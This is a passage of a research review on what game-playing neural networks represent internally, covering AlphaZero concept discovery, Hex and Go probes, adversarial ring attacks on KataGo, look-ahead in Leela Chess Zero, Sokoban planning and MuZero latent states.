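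With enough examples, however, the concept vectors still detected the pieces in the value head with 95% to 99% accuracy. Part of this accuracy may come from how the researchers made the data. They obtained positions without a piece by removing it from the board, and removing a queen usually changes who is winning, so a vector could succeed partly by tracking the value. Detecting that a queen is present also takes much less information than locating it, and the value head's 64 numbers leave little room for a full map of the board alongside everything else the value depends on.

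In the same version, Schut and colleagues report a test they call concept amplification, in which they strengthened a concept's vector in the activations and examined the effect on AlphaZero's choice of moves. Unlike the labelled probes, this test gives evidence that AlphaZero uses the directions the method finds. It supports the method in general more than any particular new concept, and, as with other edits to activations, the edited state may be one that no real position would produce.

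### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept each puzzle belonged to. Each player saw about 24 to 32 different positions, or 36 to 48 puzzles if the first set is counted twice.

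| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The 2025 version keeps the ranks and filter percentages from the 2023 version but adds these counts. The fourth player's counts work out to a gain of 9 percentage points, whereas the published gain of 6 would fit seven correct out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 correct (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

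Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because if each change is a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for these results. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin than with the published standard error.

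A larger problem is that the study describes no control group for the grandmasters. The student networks had one, since some of them trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without one, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues mention that the first round may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible. The puzzles used before and after training also differed, and although they were split at random, a few easier ones in the second set could account for much of a player's gain. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

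The scoring is another difficulty, because it counted only AlphaZero's own move as correct. The 2023 version of the paper shows positions in which other moves were about as good. A player who chose one of those moves in the first round got no credit, and a player who later learned which moves AlphaZero prefers would score higher without playing any better. AlphaZero does have preferences of this kind, such as its strong but inconsistent ones in the Ruy Lopez.

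In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. In one of the lines that follow, White gives up the queen for only a knight and a bishop and comes out better, but the same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn is still on h7.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but they consider it new to combine it with a queen sacrifice made for long-term gain. Lichess' post gives a plainer explanation, which is that AlphaZero's advantage is in calculation. Strong players, it argues, often know the relevant idea but miss the move because they overlook something critical later in the line or misjudge which idea matters more. The study can't really separate the two explanations, since a correct answer needs both the idea and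 the calculation. The grandmasters' comments fit both explanations, since they called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural" but also found the positions very complicated.

One difficulty is that a concept vector comes with no description. Schut and colleagues mapped how the concept behind this puzzle relates to labelled ones and found links to space and to recapturing pieces, which narrows down its meaning but doesn't fully determine it. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) start from descriptions instead. They have language models write short programs that detect a pattern on the board, then keep the patterns that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Fifteen titled players preferred the resulting explanations to the same models' unaided ones in about 60% of comparisons. The patterns explain why a move is good, but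 Press and Golubev don't claim that any engine represents them internally.

### Beyond human knowledge and beyond what winning needs

Even if every concept Schut and colleagues found is new to humans, that wouldn't show that AlphaZero knows more than winning requires, because something people don't know can still affect the game. In the bishop puzzle, the position of one pawn decides whether the queen sacrifice wins or loses, so we should expect a network that plays the puzzle well to represent it, however unfamiliar the plan is to a grandmaster. People can also know things that don't affect the result, such as where a knight stood three moves before a capture in a game they watched.

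The method also selected for concepts that matter for choosing moves. It used positions where a stronger and a weaker AlphaZero disagreed about the move, looked for vectors that separated lines the search chose from lines it rejected, and kept a concept only if it helped a student predict AlphaZero's choice. A fact with no bearing on play, like the colour of a dead stone in Hex, would fail at each stage even if the network stored it perfectly. The absence of such facts among the surviving concepts is therefore not evidence about whether AlphaZero encodes them.

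The method comes closest to finding knowledge that winning does not require when AlphaZero prefers one of two equally good moves. A vector that predicts this preference would describe AlphaZero's habits rather than the demands of the game. Schut and colleagues try to exclude such cases by discarding pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts. Some may remain because a habit can itself produce unequal visit counts, and the puzzles with several good answers suggest that a few did. A search for unneeded knowledge could instead keep only pairs that a much deeper search rates as equal, and test whether a vector still predicts which line AlphaZero picks in new positions. If the same vector failed on a separately trained network with the opposite preference, that would suggest it describes one network's history more than chess.

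## Board structure, irrelevant cells and missing concepts in Hex and Go

One of the nine concepts in the Hex study by Lovering and colleagues is the dead cell, an empty cell whose colour can't affect the winner. This comes closer than anything in the chess studies to a concept that provably makes no difference to the game. The study's network also had to learn the shape of the board.

### Nine concepts on a 9×9 board

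Lovering and colleagues studied AlphaZero-style agents that another researcher, Andy Jones, had trained on a 9×9 board. They concentrated on the strongest, whose network has eight layers of 512 units. Moving first and running 64 simulations per move, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. (With perfect play the first player always wins at Hex, so a flawless agent would have won them all.)

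Seven of the concepts are patterns that help one of the players. The simplest is the bridge, which is two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player takes the other and the stones connect. Three larger shapes also guarantee a connection between stones, and edge patterns guarantee one between a stone and a side of the board. The other two patterns involve ladders, in which an attacker pushes along an edge and the defender has to block every move. In a bottleneck the defender stops the attacker, and in an escape a stone further along lets the attacker get through. The last two concepts, dead cells and captured cells, are places where a player should not move.

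For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards to train and test the probes. They placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and scattered enemy stones around it. To make boards without the concept, they moved the pattern's stones to random cells. In the "short-term" version, the pattern also connects to the player's edges, so using it is enough to win. In the "long-term" version, it helps but doesn't guarantee a win. They probed every layer at 21 stages of training and used shuffled boards to measure selectivity.

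Lovering and colleagues also ran behavioural tests on 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, the opponent attacks one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it takes the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. Lovering and colleagues point out that every test could be described as stopping an opponent who is about to complete a chain, although the agent's scores differed between concepts. The probes had high selectivity for most short-term concepts and slightly lower selectivity for long-term ones.

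### How the network learns which cells touch

DeepMind's AlphaZero has the board's geometry built in, since each layer combines a square with its neighbours. Jones's network receives the board as a flat list of numbers, which its first layer multiplies by a table of weights. Nothing in this design distinguishes two adjacent cells from two at opposite corners, so the network could have learned equally well if someone had renumbered the cells at random before training.

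To find out whether it had worked out the geometry, Lovering and colleagues took the first-layer weights $e_i$ that belong to each cell $i$ and compared every pair of cells by their dot product:

$$e_i \cdot e_j = \sum_k e_{ik}\, e_{jk}$$

This score is large when stones on the two cells push the same first-layer units in the same direction. For example, with only two units, cells with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) would score 4, while cells with weights (2, 1) and (−1, 1) would score −1.

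By three-quarters of the way through training, the highest-scoring partners of each cell were almost exactly its real neighbours. They later matched completely, then diverged slightly. This evidence is unusually clean because the comparison uses no trained probe that could have learned the geometry itself.

The drift occurs along a player's own edges, where the weights begin to link cells that are two apart. Two stones on a player's own edge are connected through that edge even if they don't touch. So the network may be learning which cells connect in the game, which differs slightly from which cells are adjacent on the grid.

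Winning requires knowing which cells touch, because a player wins by forming a chain of touching stones. The result still shows that an agent can learn the structure of its board from self-play when the outcome depends on that structure. However, it concerns the network's weights and is weaker evidence about what the latent state for a particular position retains.

### Search finds the moves first

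The Hex agent began to represent the board's geometry about halfway through training, at around the same time as the other concepts and after it had begun to improve on the behavioural tests. In the bridge test, the correct move had begun to stand out from the alternatives even before the agent started passing. Lovering and colleagues considered whether early knowledge of the board explained this, but the agent learned the geometry too late for that.

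Behaviour also improved before probe accuracy did, and the full search passed the tests before the policy network could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the concepts are first found through search, and that the network learns them as it trains to match the search. This makes sense for the bridge, because the correct reply wins at once on the test boards, so a search that tries it reaches the true result even if the network has no representation of a bridge.

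The order is less certain than it sounds. Lovering and colleagues date the start of learning from a 5% rise over the baseline, and that rise in a test score isn't obviously equivalent to the same rise in probe accuracy. The two ladder concepts were exceptions. Probes detected them easily from the start, perhaps because ladders run along the edges and so come in fewer arrangements. Their selectivity was low.

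Short-term concepts were easiest to read in the last layers and long-term ones in the middle layers, and smaller networks with two or four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to gather, or that they directly affect the next move and so are represented close to the output. Another possibility is that a probe for a short-term bridge could succeed by reading the network's estimate of who is winning, which should be clearest near the output. A helpful pattern that connects to both of a player's edges means that the player is winning, and moving the pattern's stones elsewhere usually destroys the win.

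### Dead cells and wasted moves

Dead and captured cells were harder for probes to detect than the other concepts, and Lovering and colleagues single out dead cells as especially poorly encoded. The agent also did worse on the behavioural test for these cells, in which it plays both sides from a board containing such a cell and fails if it ever plays there. At the end of training, it still made these pointless moves in about 25% of the tests, counting dead and captured cells together.

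The network's poor recognition of dead cells doesn't show that it discards what winning doesn't require. The outcome-irrelevant fact is the colour of a dead stone, not whether a cell is dead. If anything, the result suggests that irrelevant colours survive, because a network that recognises dead cells poorly can't single out those colours to erase. This network also has plenty of room to keep them, with 81 cells of two possible colours (162 inputs) feeding a layer of 512 units. A direct test, which Lovering and colleagues didn't run, would exchange the colours of one dead black stone and one dead white stone and check whether the late layers, the value or the policy change.

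The researchers attribute the concept's weak encoding to training that hardly rewards it. The loss treats a win in 30 moves the same as a win in 20, so a wasted move isn't penalized once the game is decided. In one position, the agent could have won immediately but usually played a move that won a turn later. In another, where it had a guaranteed win, 49 of 100 continuations took longer than necessary. MoHex avoids this only because its programmers hard-coded it to complete the winning chain.

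Such habits persist because of the search rule. Suppose the policy gives 60% to a slow winning move with a value of 0.99 and 30% to an immediate win with a value of 1. Under KataGo's formula, 64 simulations shared between these two moves would split about 42 to 22 in favour of the slow one. The difference in value is too small to outweigh the policy's preference, so the network trains on roughly the same two-to-one split it started with.

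This explains the wasted moves well, but the weak probe results less well. A wasted move can lose a close game, so training gives the network some reason to recognise dead cells.

Dead cells are difficult to identify in general, so the concept might be harder. That can't fully explain the result, though, because the test boards used only small patterns in which a few nearby stones determine whether a cell is dead.

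The test boards have randomly scattered stones and may never occur in self-play, so a network could handle dead cells well in real games and badly on these boards. That problem applies to all nine concepts, so it explains the gap only if it affects dead cells more than bridges. Random stones can also create a dead cell by accident on a board labelled as having none, which would lower a probe's score whatever the network had learned.

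The comparison between the behavioural tests is also biased against the agent. For the helpful patterns, Lovering and colleagues built positions where the wrong move loses, because they knew that the agent delays winning when it safely can. When they removed that pressure, its scores on those patterns fell too. The dead-cell test had no such pressure, so the 25% combines cases where the agent doesn't recognise a dead cell with cases where playing in one doesn't affect the outcome. Training a second agent with a small penalty for long games and repeating the probes would help separate these cases.

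### Ladders in Go

In Hex the agent neglects a concept that seldom changes the result. Go programs have weaknesses in concepts that can decide the game.

A ladder in Go, which beginners learn early, is a sequence in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a stone and the other keeps extending it by one, so that the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the stones are captured. If they reach another stone of their own color first, they usually escape, and the attacker is left with a ruined position.

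*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019) describes an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. It learned ladders slowly, and its mistake rate on 100 ladder positions rose and fell throughout training without ever reaching zero. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which process the board through small local windows, are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. The network would have to follow the chase step by step, and one distant stone can decide whether the same local shape wins or loses. Distance alone isn't the obstacle, because information moves two points per block and can cross a 19×19 board well within the network's 20 blocks.

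*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists ladders among the imperfections of programs trained this way. KataGo's developer gave the network an extra input that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, rather than relying on it to learn ladders itself. Good ladder play by KataGo is therefore not evidence that self-play teaches the concept.

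### Probes built from human commentary

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their concepts from what Go players write about games. They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers. They then trained linear probes on the activations of two networks, ELF OpenGo and a much weaker one that had learned to imitate human games, to predict whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term.

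Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a probe gives a higher value to a random position whose comment uses the word than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
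| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Demanding an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But comments are noisy labels, because reviewers mention threats that never happen and leave out eyes and ataris that both players can see. The network may therefore represent eyes even if the score for "eye" is low. High scores can also mislead. Pincers and joseki belong mostly to the opening, so a probe could partly predict those terms by detecting a nearly empty board. One control word, "opponents", scored 0.89 on ELF OpenGo, presumably because it correlates with something else in the position.

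The two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97. One network learned from self-play and the other from human games, so the scores seem to depend more on the words and positions than on the training method.

Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect a few patterns directly on the board, including walls, cuts and ladders. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.98 on ELF OpenGo and did best in the early layers, while probes for the terms from comments did best in later layers. So a network can represent that a ladder is present and still predict its outcome incorrectly.

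### Circular groups

Researchers found the most serious gap in a Go program's knowledge by training opponents to look for one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, which is well beyond human strength, and 72% of 50 games at ten million.

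It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

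Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, so that the ring is complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. Extra training against the attack changed the same channels. The network therefore responds to whether the ring is closed but still gets the result wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't edit those channels to see whether the evaluation changed.

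KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A ring-shaped group could easily make such a method fail. For example, if each stone passes information about escape routes to its neighbours, the information can travel all the way round the ring and be counted twice.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups. The original attack soon stopped working and lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it won 47% of games against the patched network at 4,096 simulations.

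Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. One consisted of nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the updated KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play to about the level of top human players. For each repair, they trained a new attacker against the repaired program. The table gives the results when the repaired program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

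| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Circular positions added to self-play (KataGo network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three attackers still used circular groups, with variations a human would find trivial in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. The repairs did make attacks take more compute. One new attacker beat the program from the arms race in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in only 4% at 4,096.

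The transformer's defeat is evidence that convolution alone isn't to blame, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. They also say that Go programs fail to represent circular shapes, but some channels do respond to a closed ring, so it is safer to say that the programs fail to evaluate such shapes correctly.

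Players still talk about the weakness. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play stupidly. He made the remark on a livestream, and it was not a test of a particular network.

### How often a mistake occurs and what it costs

Dead cells and circular groups are neglected for nearly opposite reasons, and the training loss explains both. Training minimises an average over the positions in self-play games:

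$$L = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s)$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often position $s$ occurs and $\ell(s)$ is the network's error there. A concept matters to training only in proportion to how often it comes up multiplied by how much error ignoring it causes. In a decided game, ignoring a dead cell causes almost no error. Misjudging a circular group can lose a won game, but if such groups appeared in one position in 100,000, getting every one completely wrong would add only 0.00004 to AlphaZero's average squared error in predicting results, which has a maximum of 4. A comment under *Beyond the Board*, an online post about these attacks, similarly argues that ordinary fights between large groups are common in self-play, circular ones are rare, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to circular ones.

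The rarity of ring attacks in training can't fully explain the program's losses to them. During the arms race, 18% of the training games were against an attacker that builds rings, and the program still lost to slightly different rings. A beginner can learn the defence from a short explanation, but the network seems to have learned how to handle only the particular shapes in its training games, not the general rule.

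A missing concept is therefore poor evidence that a network encodes only what winning requires. KataGo misjudges circular groups, which can decide a game, and its policy may well also preserve habits that don't affect the result. Self-play trains a network to reduce its errors on the positions reached during training, so the network can lack some of what perfect play requires while encoding information that perfect play doesn't need.

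## Future moves represented inside the network

AlphaZero's policy has to predict which moves the search will favour, and it should do this better if the network works out some continuations itself. In principle, though, the network could evaluate only the current position and leave the future to the search. The probe for mate threats in AlphaZero suggested that the network takes some of the opponent's replies into account. Researchers have since looked for representations of specific future moves inside a network. A network with such representations contains information about how the game will unfold, as well as who is winning.

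### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero without its search. The network had learned from an earlier model's search results, which is close to how AlphaZero was trained. It is a transformer with 15 layers, and it keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 components called attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes from every square. The policy's score for a move depends only on the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves in the numbers for their squares.

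The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook move to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third.

A puzzle stayed in the set only if a much smaller Leela network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less and the full network gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because otherwise the third move would depend on which reply the opponent chose. About 22,500 puzzles passed. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the filtering.

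### Patching the squares of future moves

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a second position by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece. They chose changes that ruined the winning move according to the full network but hardly affected the small network's move probabilities, so that the changes would mainly affect computations the small network lacks. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original one, one square in one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

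In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% only to 37%. The altered square had the largest effect in early layers and the first move's target in late ones. This is expected, since the input differs at the altered square and the network reads the move from the first move's target.

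One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry information from the third move's target back to the first move's target. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight between those two squares was the largest of the head's 4,096. Setting that weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 (from 50% to 18%, for example) in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also identified 22 heads whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, so that later layers couldn't use them to compute what a rook there would attack. This cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, all of which continued beyond the third move. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square,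 had little effect.

### Reading the third move

They also trained a probe to predict the third move's target square $t_3$ from the first move's target $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations for square $y$, and the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$. It scores how well each square's activations match those at $t_1$, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

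The gap is strong evidence that training makes the third move easier to read from the network. The 92% applies only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and that have a nearly forced reply, so it doesn't measure how often Leela represents the third move in ordinary games. It would also be useful to probe the small network on the same puzzles, since that network fails to find the moves.

All the effects are weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 combined. Jenner and colleagues stress that they tested one line of play at a time, so they can't say whether Leela compares several. In the conference version, they add that the results also hold for the value output, probably because the policy and value heads share most of the network.

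### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the player's fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, because patching its square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than on an untrained network.

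The size of the effect depends on which moves land on the same square. It is strongest when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. It is weakest when the player's next move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz found roughly the same ordering for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. The mechanism is also specialised, since head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate and another head matters more in lines that don't.

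The results for the opponent's moves are harder to interpret. Probes can decode these moves, but patching their squares had no clear effect when the squares differed from those of the player's own moves. This leaves a gap in the evidence for look-ahead, because a player who sacrifices a piece has to know how the opponent can respond. The effect may be spread over too many squares for patching to detect, or it may be small because the replies in these puzzles are so obvious.

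To test whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and had a clear continuation for both. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network weighs the lines against each other. However, the four groups Cruz tested contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

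In a newer Leela network, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the two leading moves. The two sets overlapped by 7.05% on average, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features, and the overlap fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move. So the network evaluates rival moves largely through separate features. This is consistent with the network comparing continuations, but it would also happen if each set of features evaluated only the immediate move, because the policy head computes each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends.

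### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They fed the state after each layer into the policy head, skipping the remaining layers, to see which move the network would choose at that point. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output didn't. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

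Leela still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and patching that move's square had an unusually large effect. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a preference for safe play in the last layers. Checks make up 76.9% of the correct moves, and 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, but Leela played a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. When the researchers edited the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The edit therefore seems to make Leela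 bolder in general, which helps in puzzles that often reward sacrifices, so its success is weaker evidence that caution had suppressed a solution Leela had already found.

Forgotten puzzles could also arise because the training target itself favours the safe move. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each forgotten puzzle. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the target would have favoured the solution. Such positions probably never came up in training. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) similarly points out that Leela's policy learned from games played with search and meets different positions when it plays without search.

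### Planning in a Sokoban agent

AlphaZero and Leela learn from a look-ahead search, and MuZero searches with an explicit learned model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that has neither a built-in search nor an explicit model. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. The agent's network has three layers and memory, and it updates its internal state three times before each step.

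Bush and colleagues probed every square for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can also take the value "never". Probes that read just the 32 activations for a square in one layer did far better than probes on the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the activation probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

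The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's directions to the activations, marking the short route as "never" and pointing towards the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits of the same size based on random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
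|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for random edits to the agent's route had standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some edits worked fairly well by disrupting the short route. The third-layer results for boxes are the clearest evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes decode.

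Extra time improves the agent's plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more internal updates, probes predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy. The extra time also let the agent solve more levels, which is evidence that it was improving its plan and not only settling on a decision. This benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the plans. Leela's network can't improve its answer this way because it processes each position in one pass through 15 layers.

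Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their evidence for evaluation is mostly examples in which the agent drops a blocked route and finds another. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for this in a similar Sokoban network. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, and they extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

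### Look-ahead or memorised patterns

Leela may instead have memorised patterns that span several moves. Strong players recognise many sacrifices without working through the replies. A network that had learned "knight to g6, pawn takes, rook mates on h4" as a single pattern would also store important information on h4, and a probe could read the rook move from it. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

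The choice of puzzles strengthens this objection. The replies are nearly forced and most lines begin with a sacrifice, so each puzzle resembles a familiar tactic more than an open position with many reasonable replies. Leela also makes errors that a reliable one-move search wouldn't. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which it gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, lower than the probability it gave a pawn capture. Removing one of the player's own pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7%.

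The piece-movement heads and the reuse of one mechanism for the third and fifth moves are hard to explain if Leela stores each tactic separately. Leela most likely combines general steps, such as working out what a rook would attack from a new square, with many learned patterns that indicate where to apply them. Cruz proposes testing the network under slightly different rules, where memorised tactics should fail more often than a general procedure.

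The Sokoban evidence for a general procedure is stronger, because the agent revises its plans and performs better when given more time. But Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan is a single route, whereas a chess plan has to work against every good reply.

The distinction matters less for what a latent state contains. Even if Leela recognises the whole tactic as a pattern, its state encodes a particular later move as well as an evaluation of the position.

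### Is look-ahead more than winning requires?

Leela's policy outputs only the next move, so its state does not have to record the third move in a line. But a knight sacrifice can't be distinguished from a lost knight without accounting for the moves that follow, and in a single pass only the network can do that. The third move therefore helps the network compute the next one, just as column parities help compute a move in Nim.

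The full program also searches, and could find the same line from cruder predictions. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela recovers forgotten puzzles with enough search, but needs more search than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer. Look-ahead in the network therefore reduces the search needed, and the training loss rewards it directly, even if a program with unlimited time could win without it.

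None of these chess experiments could have found that the network represents a future move that makes no difference to winning, because every puzzle has one winning line and the researchers tested moves from that line or a close rival. A better test would use two third moves that both win, just as a better test of AlphaZero's concept vectors would use equally good options. Cruz found ten puzzles with two mating third moves, which is too few to train a probe to predict which one Leela would play, but researchers could construct more.

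## What MuZero's latent states contain

The chess, Hex and Go networks discussed so far receive a real position every time they evaluate one. MuZero's search instead uses latent states that its dynamics network unrolls from the first one, so any information the first state lacks or the dynamics network distorts is lost for the rest of that line. MuZero's loss has no reconstruction term, so if these states still encode the board, training on results and moves has preserved that information, or at least not removed it.

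To examine these states, researchers have plotted them directly, which works only when a state consists of a few numbers. They have also trained decoders, networks that reconstruct the observed board or screen from a latent state. Anyone can check a decoder's pictures by eye, but the pictures depend on the decoder's training as well as on what the state contains.

### A latent state of four numbers

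De Vries and colleagues trained MuZero on MountainCar, a standard control problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The car's position and velocity describe the situation completely, but MuZero's latent state consisted of four numbers.

To plot four dimensions, they used principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For $N$ latent states $s_i$ with average $\bar s$, these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

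$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - \bar s)(s_i - \bar s)^\top$$

in order of their eigenvalues. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), for example, vary only along the diagonal, so one direction describes them fully. Plotting the first three directions of a four-number state drops only the one along which the states vary least. PCA can rotate and flatten a cloud of points but can't bend it, so any large curve in the plot is present in the states themselves.

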